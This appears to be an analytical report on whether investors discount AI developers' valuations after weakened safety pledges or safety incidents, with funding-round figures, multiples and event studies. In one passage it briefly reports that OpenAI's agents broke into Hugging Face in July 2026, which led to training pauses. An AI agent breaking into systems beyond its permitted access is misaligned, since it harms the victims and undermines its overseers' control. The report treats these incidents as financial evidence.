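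Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in the same week in May 2024. OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its other research, a change that had begun weeks earlier. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team was short of computing power, as Leike had said, and that the shortage had worsened after the board tried to remove Sam Altman. Fortune (2024) also reported that at least eight more researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left by late August.

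Investors therefore had plenty of warning before October, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion (OpenAI, *New funding to scale the benefits of AI*, 2024). Excluding the new money, existing shares were worth about 75% more than in the February sale.

OpenAI's revenue had grown about as fast as its valuation. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) puts the company's run rate at $2 billion in 2023, and Fortune (2024) cites revenue of $300 million for August 2024, or $3.6 billion a year. The valuation was 43 times run rate in February and 44 times in October. By this measure, investors paid about as much for each dollar of revenue after the safety team's collapse as before it.

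The result changes if the February price is dated to October 2023, when OpenAI and the buyers were negotiating it. Clark reported at the time, in *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares*, that a valuation of at least $80 billion would be more than 60 times annualised revenue. Measured from that date, the multiple fell by more than a quarter over the following year. A researcher could therefore find no discount or a large one, depending on the date used for the same share sale.

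Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round paid mostly for expected growth. OpenAI projected revenue of $11.6 billion for the following year, more than three times its annualized revenue in August. Fortune calculated that the new valuation was 13 times this projection, compared with 5.3 times for Google's parent, Alphabet, and about 16 times for Nvidia. An investor who cut their valuation of OpenAI by 10% because of the departures, but raised their revenue forecast by 11%, would have paid about the same price as before.

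### OpenAI's looser framework and its restructuring

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how it tests for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it requires. In April 2025 the company added a clause that lets it relax those requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. In the same update, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's main dangers.

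About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a $40 billion round at a $300 billion valuation in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025). It was next valued in October, when current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, according to Ghaffary's *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025). The valuation had risen 67% in six months.

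OpenAI had allowed employees to sell more than $10 billion of shares. They sold less than that, and Ghaffary's source suggested this was because they were confident in the company. If many of them had lost faith in it over safety, they would probably have sold more. But employees who expected a higher price later would also have kept their shares, whatever they thought of the framework.

SoftBank bought shares in that sale on top of its commitment to the $300 billion round, according to Fortune (2025), so it was investing in the same company at two very different prices. The prices differed because SoftBank had agreed to the lower one months earlier. Anyone who dated both prices by when the money arrived would mistake the gap for a sudden change of opinion.

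OpenAI's valuation may have risen from 50 to 58 times revenue or fallen from 75 to less than 25 times, depending on the revenue figures used, so these multiples don't show how investors responded. For the end of 2024, OpenAI (2026) gives revenue of $1 billion a quarter, or $4 billion a year, while Friar gives a run rate of $6 billion. The $300 billion valuation was therefore 75 or 50 times revenue. RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale* reports revenue of about $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025, or $8.6 billion a year, and the run rate had passed $20 billion by the end of that year. The $500 billion valuation was 58 times the lower figure and less than 25 times the higher one.

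OpenAI completed its restructuring later that October. The change turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit still controls, and removed the caps on investors' profits. Critics saw the restructuring as a retreat from the company's founding purpose, and Elon Musk was already suing to stop it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let it proceed only after OpenAI agreed to conditions, including a safety committee with the power to halt a release. The restructuring changed who profits from OpenAI and how its owners govern it, but it didn't clearly weaken any promise about a model.

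Removing the profit caps would have raised the price of OpenAI's shares even if every investor had disliked the effect on safety. Suppose a share has an even chance of paying $200 or nothing, but a cap limits its owner to $150. The share is worth $75 with the cap and $100 without it, so removing the cap raises the price by a third.

Investors had probably priced in much of that gain already. Those in the round that valued OpenAI at $157 billion could reportedly ask for their money back if it didn't convert to a for-profit company within two years, so they had been expecting a restructuring since 2024.

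OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the first $110 billion of the next round on 27 February 2026, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Existing shares had gained 46% since the employee sale. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied 90% of the eventual total. Amazon and Nvidia are also OpenAI's suppliers, so the price is weak evidence of what they thought of its safety record.

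### Anthropic's pause pledge and its falling multiple

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) removed the company's general pledge to pause but kept a narrower duty to delay. The company must still hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. For investors, the change made a costly delay less likely but still possible.

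Some investors may never have expected Anthropic to pause. Williams and Freund, who follow these policies closely, already thought it unlikely. The company had also loosened parts of the policy before. In October 2024, it raised the maximum time between full assessments of a model from three months to six, and in May 2025 it narrowed the group of insiders its security measures had to stop. An investor who read those revisions could have expected the company to loosen the policy further.

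After Anthropic dropped the pledge, its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion in three and a half months. Quartz (2026) noted that this took it past OpenAI. However, investors paid a lower multiple of run-rate revenue than in February. Anthropic's run rate had just passed $47 billion, which at February's multiple would have valued the company at $1,276 billion, or $311 billion more. The multiple had been falling before Anthropic changed its policy, so this gap is not clear evidence of a penalty for dropping the pledge.

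| Round | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | At most 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | Over $47 billion | At most 21 |

Data Phoenix reports the September valuation, and Anthropic announced the $5 billion run rate with that round. The ratio of valuation to run-rate revenue fell by about a quarter between September and February, a period in which the policy's changelog records no revisions. It fell by about a quarter again between February and May, though in less time. Investors must have had another reason for the earlier fall, and that reason could also explain the later one.

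Revenue growth is the obvious possible explanation for a lower multiple of valuation to revenue. Suppose investors expect a company's revenue to level off at $100 billion a year, and they value it at $400 billion. When its annual run rate is $10 billion, the multiple is 40. When the run rate reaches $20 billion, the multiple is 20, even if investors' expectations haven't changed, because the $400 billion valuation already included the extra revenue.

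Anthropic's revenue also grew far faster than its recent history suggested. Anthropic said its run rate had been growing at least tenfold a year, a pace that would have taken it from $14 billion to about $25 billion in three months, but it reached $47 billion. Investors may have assumed that some of the unexpected revenue would otherwise have come later, and raised their valuation proportionally less than revenue rose.

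Benchmarks based on the same numbers can therefore point in opposite directions:

| Assumption | Valuation expected in May | Actual valuation compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| February's multiple stays the same | $1,276 billion | 24% lower |
| February's multiple stays the same, and only tenfold yearly growth counts | $676 billion | 43% higher |
| Price responds to run rate as it did from September to February | $880 billion | 10% higher |

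The last row is based on September to February, the only earlier interval with figures for both price and revenue. Run rate grew 2.8-fold over that interval and the price of existing shares grew 1.9-fold, which is 2.8 raised to the power of 0.63. From February to May, run rate grew 3.4-fold. If the same relationship had held, the value of existing shares would have risen 2.1-fold, to $815 billion. Adding the $65 billion of new money gives a total of $880 billion.

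This is the fairest of the three benchmarks because it allows for the multiple's usual decline, but it is sensitive to the September run rate. If that run rate was $5.5 billion instead of $5 billion, the expected valuation rises to $946 billion and the apparent reward shrinks from 10% to 2%. The benchmark is also based on only one earlier interval, which isn't enough to tell how much the relationship normally varies.

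Investors may also have agreed on the price weeks before the announcement, while run rate was climbing quickly. If they settled on $965 billion when run rate was about $36 billion, the multiple of run rate they paid was unchanged from February. Cloud companies provided $15 billion of the round, which they had promised earlier.

OpenAI's March valuation is another reason to doubt that the multiple measures investors' trust. It was about 36 times the company's revenue run rate of $24 billion, well above Anthropic's multiple in either February or May. If investors were using low multiples to punish weak safety commitments, they would have been punishing Anthropic much more than OpenAI, which had loosened its own framework a year earlier. Growth doesn't explain OpenAI's higher multiple, because its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's, but the large share of its funding that came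 from strategic investors might.

### Did investors reward Anthropic for dropping the pledge?

An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. An investor who agreed would expect Anthropic to earn more without the pledge than with it, and so might reward the company for dropping it.

The growth that lifted Anthropic's valuation began before the company weakened its safety pledge. By 12 February, run-rate revenue from its programming tool Claude Code had already more than doubled since the start of the year. To credit the new policy with the growth that followed, someone would have to name a model or product that Anthropic released by May and that the old policy would have delayed, and nobody seems to have done so.

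In the same week, Anthropic also sent investors a very different signal by keeping its limits on military use. CNN reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, planned to use emergency production powers against the company if it didn't give way (carried by CP24, 2026). OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) quotes Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's best-known AI project, calling those limits "reasonable". The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk on 5 March (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #69*).

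By May, investors were valuing a company that had weakened a promise about catastrophic risk and lost government work by keeping a different one. Some may have valued it less because of the lost work. Others may have come to trust its promises more, despite the new policy. The $965 billion valuation combines all of these opinions.

### xAI's scandals and its sale to SpaceX

xAI's cases are mainly safety incidents. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, which xAI owns. There was some backsliding in the background. Days before, xAI had changed Grok's instructions so that it wouldn't shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company had also promised a final version of its safety framework by May and didn't publish it until August.

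The last valuation before those posts came from Musk's merger of xAI with X in March 2025, which valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. In January 2026 the combined company announced that it had raised $20 billion, above its target of $15 billion. It didn't disclose a valuation, but press reports put the figure at about $230 billion. Excluding the new money, that is 86% more than the combined $113 billion in March 2025. But Musk controlled both sides of the merger, so no independent investor had agreed to the earlier price.

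As xAI's funding round closed, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women, and in some cases children, without their consent. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. We can't infer investors' reaction from the round, because reports had already mentioned a $230 billion valuation in November, before the images spread.

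SpaceX bought xAI in early February with its own shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, 9% above the January figure, and SpaceX at $1 trillion, 25% above its valuation in a December share sale. xAI's smaller rise is weak evidence of a discount for the scandal, because Musk again controlled both companies and the valuations only determined how their shareholders divided the merged company. Many people owned shares in both and had little reason to argue about the split.

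Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI that February is slightly better evidence, because the Saudi company was an outside buyer and the scandal was public by then. At least one large investor was willing to fund xAI anyway. However, Humain may have had strategic reasons to invest, and its xAI shares were about to be converted into SpaceX shares.

### Safe Superintelligence

Some investors have put a lot of money into a developer that promised to prioritize safety. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The founders wanted to shield their safety work from commercial pressure.

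By September 2024 the company had about ten employees and had raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it reportedly raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. The value of its existing shares had risen sixfold in seven months, although it had no product or revenue. OpenAI's shares rose by about two-thirds between its rounds of October 2024 and March 2025.

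These investors accepted a promise that would delay revenue for years, which would usually cost a developer much more than its other promises. This suggests that investors don't always see caution as a burden. The two valuations come from press reports, though, and don't show how much of the price was for safety.

Sutskever's reputation could account for most of his company's valuation. He helped start the modern boom in AI research and was OpenAI's chief scientist. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion for her own company, Thinking Machines Lab, in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. It had no product on sale either, and it hadn't promised to hold one back. The $20 billion gap between the two companies' valuations could be a premium for the safety promise, but it could equally reflect different expectations of Sutskever and Murati among investors.

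Investors may also have been buying a small chance of an enormous payoff. If they thought Safe Superintelligence had a 1% chance of becoming worth $3.2 trillion, $32 billion was a fair price before discounting for the wait. Such investors would have a financial reason to care about safety, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would be very hard to sell.

Some investors in Safe Superintelligence also backed developers with weaker safety promises. Greenoaks, which reportedly led Safe Superintelligence's April 2025 round, co-led Anthropic's round in May 2026, three months after Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. Sequoia Capital has invested in Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both funds seem to be investing in several developers to improve their chances of backing a very large success, more than choosing between developers on safety.

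Safe Superintelligence could provide a clearer test than any case in the table. Sutskever said in November 2025 that the company might release something earlier than planned. If it does and then raises money, investors will be valuing a company with little history apart from the promise it has just weakened. They might still pay more, because a product would bring in the company's first revenue.

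### How large a discount could growth hide?

A growing company can lose a large part of its value to a broken promise and still announce a record valuation. If its value would otherwise have grown by a factor of G between two rounds, the new price is lower than the old one only when:

Discount > 1 − 1/G

The smallest rise in valuation among the OpenAI cases was from $500 billion to $730 billion, a factor of 1.46. If a company's value would otherwise have grown that much, a 30% discount would still leave its valuation slightly higher. Anthropic's existing shares rose by a factor of 2.37 between February and May 2026. With that much underlying growth, a 55% discount would still leave the share price higher.

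Anthropic's revenue narrows the range a little. If investors had applied a 50% discount, the company would have been worth $1,930 billion with its pledge intact, or 41 times its revenue run rate. Buyers paid a lower multiple in September 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller, so such a large discount is hard to believe. A 25% discount can't be ruled out, because it implies a multiple of 27 with the pledge intact, the same as in February. A 25% reward can't be ruled out either. It implies that investors would have paid only 16 times run rate if Anthropic had kept its pledge.

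Investors could therefore have cut Anthropic's valuation by about $320 billion for dropping the pledge, or raised it by about $190 billion, without the effect being noticeable in the published figures. A collapse like WeWork's would have been obvious, and none of these developers had one.

Pooling the cases doesn't help much, because there are only six, from three companies in a single boom. Detecting an average discount of 5% would take hundreds of pairs of funding rounds. Comparing each developer with its rivals is no better, because the three largest private American developers all appear in the table.

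## Private valuations after safety incidents and training pauses

Growth could have hidden a large discount in every funding round up to the spring of 2026. That autumn, after months of safety trouble, OpenAI had to lower the valuation it was asking for. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused some training in August and again in September, and at the end of September it held back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't meet the company's internal safety standards. It then sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By early November it had received about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion.

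The breach was a safety incident and the pauses were precautions, so neither is an example of a developer weakening its safety commitments. Investors might react more strongly to a broken commitment than to an accident, or less strongly.

### How the round shrank

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, reports that investors approached OpenAI first and by mid-September had proposed investing at a $1.2 trillion valuation, while OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. The proposal was about 41% above the March valuation, even though the Hugging Face breach and the August pause were already public. Investors might have offered more without the incidents. OpenAI's run rate had grown from $24 billion to more than $40 billion. At March's multiple, that would have implied a valuation of over $1.4 trillion, although multiples usually fall as a company grows.

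Sam Altman had by then ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI wanted to adjust to new safety requirements "without the pressure of being a newly public company". The round was meant to replace the money a listing would have raised. By Altman's account, then, OpenAI needed the round partly because of the new safety requirements.

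He may have had other reasons to delay a listing. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports that Greg Brockman acknowledged a slowdown in the first half of the year, which a prospectus would have made public. But waiting was expensive, because a listing would release $35 billion from Amazon, more than OpenAI first sought from all investors in the autumn.

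By 30 October OpenAI had cut its fundraising target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and some investors had reduced their planned investments. The Business Times' *OpenAI slashes funding target by US$10 billion amid tech rout* names a group from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, as the likely largest participant. The deal would also give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region, so the Emirati group may have had strategic reasons to invest beyond the value of the shares.

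Reports differ on how much OpenAI has raised. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* repeats CNBC's 12 November figure of $15 billion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Financial Times still put the total at about $11 billion on 1 December. The higher figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. OpenAI had given investors more time to commit, so the round had not closed and its terms were not final. One adviser described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors.

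OpenAI lowered its price by 11% but raised only 37% of the $30 billion it first wanted. When a company won't lower its price further, reluctant investors buy fewer shares or none, so the amount raised is better evidence of their reluctance than the valuation is, though it doesn't show why they were reluctant.

### What reports blamed

Hindustan Times blamed falling AI shares, infrastructure spending and the politics of data centres after the midterm elections. But OpenAI had already cut its target before the elections on 3 November. The Daily Upside's *Anthropic’s IPO Stares Down a Wobbly AI Trade* described a round at $1.2 trillion on 27 October. Unless investors had predicted the result, the elections can help explain only why OpenAI struggled to raise the rest of the money.

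The fall in AI shares fits the dates better. By 30 October, the Nasdaq had dropped 7.8% from its record close on 6 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI cuts funding target by $10 billion, FT reports*. If OpenAI's value normally moves about 1.4 times as much as the index, that drop would account for the whole 11% cut. An unnamed OpenAI backer gave a similar explanation in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B*, saying the fundraising began amid enthusiasm for AI, before a sharp reversal.

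Investors also had complaints about OpenAI itself. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reports that in September the company told investors its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, down from the nearly $70 billion it had told them a month earlier. A valuation of $1.4 trillion is about 20 times the earlier figure. Applying the same multiple to $50 billion gives $1 trillion, so this correction alone could justify a bigger cut than OpenAI made. Some investors may have known about the correction when they discussed $1.4 trillion, while others probably learned of it from the Financial Times in October.

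OpenAI also had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, compared with about $567 million at Anthropic, according to Faisal. The $11 billion OpenAI raised would not cover another loss of that size.

The investors who complained to the Financial Times did so anonymously. In the summaries by Landymore, Faisal and TechCentral.ie, they object to OpenAI's price, losses and unclear figures, and none mentions safety. SoftBank, Founders Fund and T. Rowe Price, which Hindustan Times named as investors in the round, declined to comment to Bloomberg. Their silence is poor evidence that safety didn't matter to them, because an investor has little to gain from publicly criticising a company it part-owns.

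### Anthropic's valuation fell too

OpenAI's valuation appears to have fallen less than that of Anthropic, a similar developer. If investors were marking OpenAI down for its incidents, its valuation should have fallen further. The valuation that prospective buyers discussed for Anthropic's listing fell from $1.5 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion by 6 November, about 17% at the midpoint, compared with 11% for OpenAI's target. Mint's *Anthropic IPO valuation* links the lower figures to the plunge in technology shares on 5 November and to worries about data centres. Reports gave much the same causes for OpenAI's difficulties.

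The finance professor Aswath Damodaran told CNBC that AI companies are "all connected at the hip". They compete for the same investors and depend on the same forecasts of demand for AI, so bad news about the industry lowers all their values. Two similar falls within a few weeks are more likely to come from a shared shock than from investors punishing each company separately.

The difference between 11% and 17% means little because the two figures cover different weeks. For Anthropic, the table uses the highest estimate in early October, $2 trillion, and midpoints after that.

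| | Early October to 30 October | 30 October to 6 November | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target valuation | −11% | 0% | −11% |
| Anthropic's expected valuation | −28% | −14% | −38% |

The way the two companies were priced probably explains why investors seem to have turned against Anthropic much more than OpenAI over the whole period. OpenAI chose a price before the plunge of 5 November and kept to it, while Anthropic's prospective buyers could change their estimates every day. OpenAI's figures were also a seller's asking price. Measured instead from the $1.2 trillion that investors proposed in September, OpenAI's valuation rose by about 4%.

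OpenAI's original valuation target is uncertain. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) cites two investors who put it at $1.5 trillion, which would make the cut 17%, the same as Anthropic's. Reports also differ on whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money. The Paypers' *Anthropic IPO investors revisit valuation after selloff* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says it doesn't, but *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that it does. This matters less than usual because the round is small. With an original target of $1.4 trillion, the cut is between 10% and 12% either way.

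Using different share counts causes bigger errors. Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share for its IPO. Sorace (2026), in *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*, reported a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion, while Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Cut Its IPO Target by Hundreds of Billions* reported about $1.33 trillion. The lower figure seems to count only shares already issued, so comparing it with the earlier $1.5 trillion would show a misleading fall of 32%.

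The breach and the August pause were public weeks before OpenAI sought a $1.4 trillion valuation, so that figure should already have included any discount for them. The later cut could reflect those events only if investors reacted slowly or learned something new about them.

Safety concerns may also have been part of the shared shock. Mint reports that investors were weighing whether tighter AI regulation could end the rise in American shares. If break-ins by OpenAI's agents made strict rules more likely, the break-ins would have lowered Anthropic's value too, and comparing the two companies would hide the effect. News about OpenAI's finances may likewise have lowered its rivals' values. Deutscher links to a report that AI shares fell on 8 October after news of OpenAI's lower revenue.

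The amounts the two companies raised are harder to explain by a shared shock. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed in November, while OpenAI couldn't fill a $20 billion round from a similar group of investors. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor in both companies told the Financial Times. OpenAI's losses and its revenue correction are the obvious possible reasons, and some investors may have preferred public shares, which they could sell the next day. The incidents could also have contributed, but these figures don't isolate their effect.

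### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because it also had safety problems. Its Fable 5 model was suspended in June 2026, a few weeks after investors valued the company at $965 billion.

Later prices show no lasting discount. In July brokers quoted prices above the May round for the few shares on sale, and by early October the highest estimates for Anthropic's listing were about twice the May valuation. When those estimates fell later that month, The Daily Upside attributed the drop to slowing revenue growth and fears of an AI bubble.

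A short suspension would barely affect a developer's valuation unless customers left for good. Suppose a model that brings in a fifth of a developer's $47 billion run rate goes off sale for two weeks. The developer would lose about $360 million of revenue, or 0.04% of a $965 billion valuation. If the suspension instead led customers who supply 5% of revenue to leave permanently, the valuation could fall by around $48 billion.

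Some of Anthropic's customers may have moved to OpenAI. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's growth picked up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, also in June. But a better model would have won customers even if Fable 5 had never been suspended, so the matching dates are weak evidence that the suspension hurt Anthropic.

### Punishing incidents or pricing lost revenue

An investor might offer less for OpenAI after the summer of 2026 because of the breach or the training pauses. The breach could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter rules, or make OpenAI's managers look careless. The pauses could delay its models and reduce its revenue. Investors worried about the breach might therefore welcome a pause that investors worried about revenue would want to end quickly.

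The direct cost of a pause is easy to estimate. If it delays all of a developer's future profits by t years, and investors discount those profits at a yearly rate r, then:

Share of value lost = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t

| Delay, at a discount rate of 15% | Share of value lost | Loss for a $1.4 trillion developer |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5% | $7.5 billion |
| Three months | 3.4% | $48 billion |
| Ten months | 11% | $154 billion |

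To explain the cut from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, OpenAI's pauses would have had to delay its whole business by almost ten months, which seems too long for interruptions to parts of its training. The formula understates the cost if customers switch to a rival during the delay and don't return, and overstates it if rivals slow down too.

OpenAI's sales don't show much damage so far. Revenue rose by about 50% in the third quarter to $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, even though the breach and the pauses happened in that quarter. Training pauses reduce sales only later, when a new model arrives late or not at all, so any revenue lost because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra would appear in the fourth quarter at the earliest.

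OpenAI's annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the same quarter, according to Faisal, so there is little sign that the breach drove customers away. Businesses would have had the most reason to worry about agents that break into other companies' systems. Some may still have decided not to renew their contracts, which would take months to show up in revenue.

Forecasts could help separate the two explanations. If investors expected the pauses to reduce revenue, they would lower their forecasts, and the price would fall roughly in line with them. If they thought OpenAI had become more dangerous or less trustworthy, they might keep the same forecasts but pay less for each dollar of expected revenue. OpenAI has told investors to expect $105 billion in revenue in 2027, so a price of $1.25 trillion is about 12 times the next year's forecast. In its October 2024 round, investors paid between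 13 and 14 times the next year's forecast.

That small drop makes a large penalty unlikely if investors believed the forecast, but many may not have believed it after the revenue correction. An investor who privately expected revenue of $80 billion would be paying nearly 16 times revenue at the same price. A proper test would need investors' own forecasts from before July and after September, which they rarely publish.

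An investor can also be concerned about both safety and revenue. OpenAI paused training because of safety problems, so an investor who learned of the breach might expect more pauses and lower the revenue forecast. The incident would then reduce the price only by reducing expected revenue, and comparing prices with forecasts could not separate the two effects. The effect of a pause is easier to isolate in Anthropic's case, because Amodei said no incident had prompted its training pause in November.

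## Share prices of listed companies after AI failures and safety news

Researchers can compare a listed company's value from one day to the next, whereas the funding rounds of OpenAI and Anthropic were months apart. But most listed companies that have had trouble with AI also have large businesses that don't depend on it, and few had made a safety commitment they could weaken. Anthropic is the main exception, and its shares have traded only since 19 November 2026.

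### Alphabet's falls in 2023 and 2024

On 8 February 2023, Reuters pointed out a mistake in an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard. The chatbot had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell nearly 8% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. The Nasdaq fell by about 1.7%, so Alphabet's abnormal return was roughly −6% if its shares normally move in line with the index.

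The mistake hurt nobody and broke no safety promise. Investors had more reason to worry about Google's search business, because Microsoft had shown off a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology the day before the shares fell. Some of the loss may also have been disappointment with a presentation on the day of the fall, in which Google said little about when Bard would become part of its search engine.

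A year later, Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures, including some that showed German soldiers from the Second World War as Black and Asian people. Google stopped it from making images of people on Thursday 22 February 2024. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% the following Monday, a loss of about $90 billion. The pictures offended many people but were unlikely to lead to fines or damages nearly that large. Investors were probably reacting to another sign that Google was struggling to compete in AI, although the fall came two trading days later and may have had other causes.

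Alphabet's shares have also risen sharply on good news about its models. They gained 7.35% on 30 November 2026, about as much as they lost over Bard, after the investment bank Jefferies ranked Alphabet's Gemini Neon model among the best available, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). If investors mainly care about how good a developer's models are, they may ignore a weakened safety promise that doesn't make the models worse.

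### What studies of AI and share prices measure

Most research on AI and share prices concerns companies that use AI, not the developers that make safety promises. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, asked whether investors think AI is more dangerous for companies that manage risks badly. They measured the abnormal returns of American companies outside the technology sector from the trading day before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to ten trading days after it. They judged how well each company managed risk using earlier ESG ratings from the index provider MSCI, which cover areas including data privacy and product safety.

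Shares in the worst-rated fifth of companies lost 2.9% over the period, while those in the best-rated fifth gained about 1%. After allowing for size, industry and other differences, the worst-rated companies returned 2.3 percentage points less than the middle fifth, but returns did not clearly differ among the better-rated ones. The losses were concentrated at companies with high exposure to AI, measured by their staff's skills and tasks and by the data they held.

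Analysts did not cut profit forecasts more for badly rated companies than for others, but options that pay out when a share price collapses became relatively more expensive for the badly rated companies. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors expected the same profits but demanded a higher return for the added risk of a disaster.

Ceccarelli and Wang tested this by following share prices for two more years. Among companies with high exposure to AI, a strategy of buying the worst-rated shares and betting against the best-rated ones gained about 55% in 2023 and 2024. The abnormal return, which adjusts for other influences on returns, was roughly 20% a year. This is too large to be only a reward for risk. If investors had demanded an extra 20% a year for two years, the shares' prices would have fallen by about 30% at the start, and the initial falls were much smaller. Luck or good news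 about those companies must explain much of the gain. Ceccarelli and Wang put more weight on their finding that the same strategy earned no significant abnormal return among companies with little exposure to AI.

Another difficulty is that ChatGPT was released on a day when American shares rose by about 3% because the head of the Federal Reserve signalled smaller increases in interest rates. The researchers allowed for each share's usual sensitivity to the market, but the interest-rate news could still have affected badly rated companies differently from others.

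They found a similar but smaller pattern in the three days around Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023. They treat the dismissal as a warning about AI safety. Most later evidence pointed to a dispute about his honesty, though investors at the time had seen press reports that mentioned safety. The result concerns companies such as retailers and manufacturers, so it doesn't show how investors would have valued OpenAI. It suggests that if a developer makes its models riskier, some of the cost may appear in its customers' share prices instead of its own.

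In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found that AI incidents at five American banks and financial services companies came with an average abnormal loss of 21.04%. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days.

The 21% figure is hard to believe as the typical fall in share price after an AI incident. It is close to the 25% one-day fall at the first sign of a prosecuted accounting fraud, and about 25 times the average loss that Maréchal and colleagues found after cyber incidents. It is also an average of only five companies, so one company could account for almost all of it. If four had lost 2% each, the fifth must have lost 97%. A longer event window also includes more price movement unrelated to the incident. A share that typically moves 2% a day has a standard deviation of about 11% over 30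 trading days, even without an incident. The companies with incidents had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, but these problems may have existed before the incidents.

Other studies measure how investors respond to better models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of AI models, to estimate how strongly each company's shares move with growth in AI use. In the five days around a release by a leading developer, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was significant only by a looser standard than usual. Releases by other developers had less effect. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) includes an exploratory event study of announcements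 about what AI agents can do.

These studies don't test whether investors care if a new model is safe. But Borri and colleagues' results suggest that when a leading developer releases a model, other companies gain too. If so, delaying a model might lower those companies' share prices, and dropping a promise to release sooner might raise them. A researcher who used those companies as a benchmark would then underestimate the effect on the developer.

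### Companies that own a developer or part of one

SpaceX's share price would reveal only a very large reaction to a Grok scandal. xAI, which develops Grok, made up one-fifth of the combined company's value when SpaceX bought it. If SpaceX's shares typically move 4% a day relative to the market, a one-day fall would have to be about 8% relative to the market to be statistically significant by the usual test. A scandal would have to cut xAI's value by nearly 40% to cause a fall that large.

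Unrelated news about SpaceX could hide even a reaction of that size. According to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*, SpaceX shares rose on 30 November after a report that it was close to merging with Tesla. A merger would make xAI an even smaller part of the combined company.

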